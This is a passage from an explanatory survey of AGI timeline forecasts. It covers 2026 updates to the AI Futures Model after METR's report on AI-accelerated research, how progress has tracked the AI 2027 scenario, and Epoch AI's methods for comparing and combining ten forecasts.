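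In August, the group changed a definition that affects every date. Its forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a government slowdown or a long voluntary pause would make the dates later without showing that the model was wrong.

A much larger surprise came in November, when METR reported that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Their forecasts from less than three months earlier had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by then, even under Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive.

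They responded by keeping only the simulation runs in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. In those runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Requiring the runs also to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May gave a later date, because it ruled out some of the runs with the steepest growth.

Filtering is a standard way to update a simulation, but it works best when the evidence is unsurprising. Of 10,000 runs with Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 400 would have reached 1.7, so the new forecast relies on unusual combinations of parameters that nobody had reason to examine closely. Filtering also cannot fix a structural fault in the model, because every surviving run shares it. The forecasters looked for reasons their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

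Simpler extrapolations gave later dates than the filtered model. Extrapolating from the recent trend in research taste gave July or September 2027. Using the share of Anthropic's research that is automated gave late 2027, and using employees' reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Before the report, Kokotajlo had estimated a 50% chance of one before 2029. The forecasters' estimates of the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

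Other readers of the METR report changed their views less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi gives a somewhat less than 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. If they are right, the AI-driven part of that acceleration is smaller than 1.7 and the filter kept the wrong runs.

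### Reality against the scenario

A detailed scenario can also be used to measure the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's quantitative predictions for 2025 with what had happened, and found that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. By July, their preliminary figure was 75%, and the August update gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they used and how they averaged them. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

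The average hides large differences between measures. The February figure was 65% when averaged across categories of predictions, but the median for individual predictions was 84%. The largest error was in predicting AI's prominence in public opinion, which showed no progress on the chosen survey. In the story, China has merged its AI companies into one national project by mid-2026, but this had not happened either.

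By November, whether AI progress was ahead of or behind AI 2027 depended even more on the measure. Lifland and his co-authors calculated that the AI-driven acceleration implied by METR's report was five months ahead of the scenario. Naam, using company data on real research tasks, finds that the scenario overestimates the length of task AI can do by a factor of more than 100. That is nearly seven doublings, or over two years at a four-month doubling time. The two findings are compatible because the first concerns the speed of research at a company and the second concerns how much AI can reliably do alone. But a single "pace" for the whole scenario is now of little use for predicting when the automated coder will arrive.

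### Where the insights go

None of the models that follow effective compute represents insights explicitly. Cotra's model treats algorithmic progress as a smooth trend. Davidson's model, GATE and the AI Futures Model let research speed up that trend, but still treat research as a continuous flow that produces steady gains. These models can all represent a missing breakthrough only indirectly, as a very high compute requirement in some runs. In Sandberg's model, a neuroscience breakthrough can be the last step needed for emulation, but the model represents it only as a date.

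Kokotajlo has raised the omission himself, asking whether to include a yearly chance that a new paradigm changes the slope of the time-horizon trend. He also names two limitations of current models that might take a new paradigm to overcome: they do not keep learning after training as people do, and they need far more data. He thinks massively scaled-up versions of current systems might automate AI research without either advance, and that the automated researchers would then quickly find the missing methods.

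Adding insights to the basic procedure takes one extra line of code. In the earlier example of a journey of 5 units at 1 unit a year, suppose that each year ends with a 10% chance of a one-time discovery that permanently doubles the speed. About a third of runs now arrive early, the earliest after three years. The mean falls from 5 years to 4.5, but the median is still 5, so a forecaster who compared only medians would conclude that leaving out the insight had made no difference.

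A necessary insight can instead delay the outcome. If the outcome also requires a discovery that arrives at a rate of 0.1 a year, that discovery is still missing after five years in 61% of runs, regardless of compute. A smooth model can therefore predict the outcome too late if the missing insights would speed up existing methods, or too early if those methods can't succeed without them.

### Comparing the methods

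Epoch AI's review, with data from late 2022, puts ten forecasts side by side. Five come from explicit models:

| Model | Chance by 2050 | Median | Average weight from Epoch AI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 47% | 2052 | 50% |
| Semi-informative priors | 11% | after 2100 | 28% |
| Phase transitions | 8% | after 2100 | 16% |
| Insight-based model | 8% | after 3000 | 3% |
| Whole brain emulation | 25% | 2064 | 3% |

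The phase-transition model is based on how often the world economy has shifted to a much faster mode of growth, as it did in the Industrial Revolution, and how much it grew between shifts. Like Davidson's semi-informative priors and the Median Group's insight model, it uses little information about current AI. All three models assign a large probability to AGI needing several unforeseen breakthroughs, which is why their medians are so late.

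The other five forecasts rest on judgement, and their medians range only from 2039 to 2060. They come from Metaculus, AI Impacts' 2022 survey, a team of successful forecasters called Samotsvety, Cotra, and Holden Karnofsky, who drew on several of the models. Epoch AI suggests that most of these forecasters relied on recent progress in machine learning. The closer agreement among these forecasts is limited evidence that they are right, because the forecasters were looking at the same progress and in some cases at each other's work.

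Epoch AI combined the models by taking a weighted average of their probabilities for each year, where each model's weight represents the probability that its assumptions are right. This gave a 27% chance by 2050 and a median of 2089. Staff members disagreed strongly about the weights. One gave the biological anchors 83% and another gave them 14%. Applied to the table, the first person's weights imply about a 41% chance by 2050, and the second person's imply 16%.

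As in the AI Impacts survey, averaging dates instead of probabilities would give the most distant dates too much influence. The biological anchors have a median of 2052 and the insight model has a median after 3000, so the average of the two dates is later than 2500. Averaging their probabilities gives a 46% chance by 2100, which puts the median not long after that.

Epoch AI combined the judgement forecasts using the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to confident answers. If one person gives an event a 99% chance and another gives it 10%, the ordinary average is 54%, but the geometric mean of their odds, 99 to 1 and 1 to 9, corresponds to 77%. This method suits forecasters who may each have strong evidence, but it is risky with careless ones, because a single answer of 0% makes the combined probability zero. Combined this way, the five judgement forecasts gave a median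 of 2045.

The forecasts describe different events, and no rule for combining them can fix that. The biological anchors forecast is for an AI with the impact of the Industrial Revolution, Samotsvety's is for an AI that passes a demanding conversation test, and Sandberg's model is for a copied brain. Brain emulation would be one route to machine intelligence, and having a second possible route should not make it arrive later. If the biological anchors and the emulation model described independent routes, the chance that at least one had succeeded by 2050 would be 60%. Averaging their two probabilities equally gives 36%, which is lower than the 47% from the biological anchors alone.
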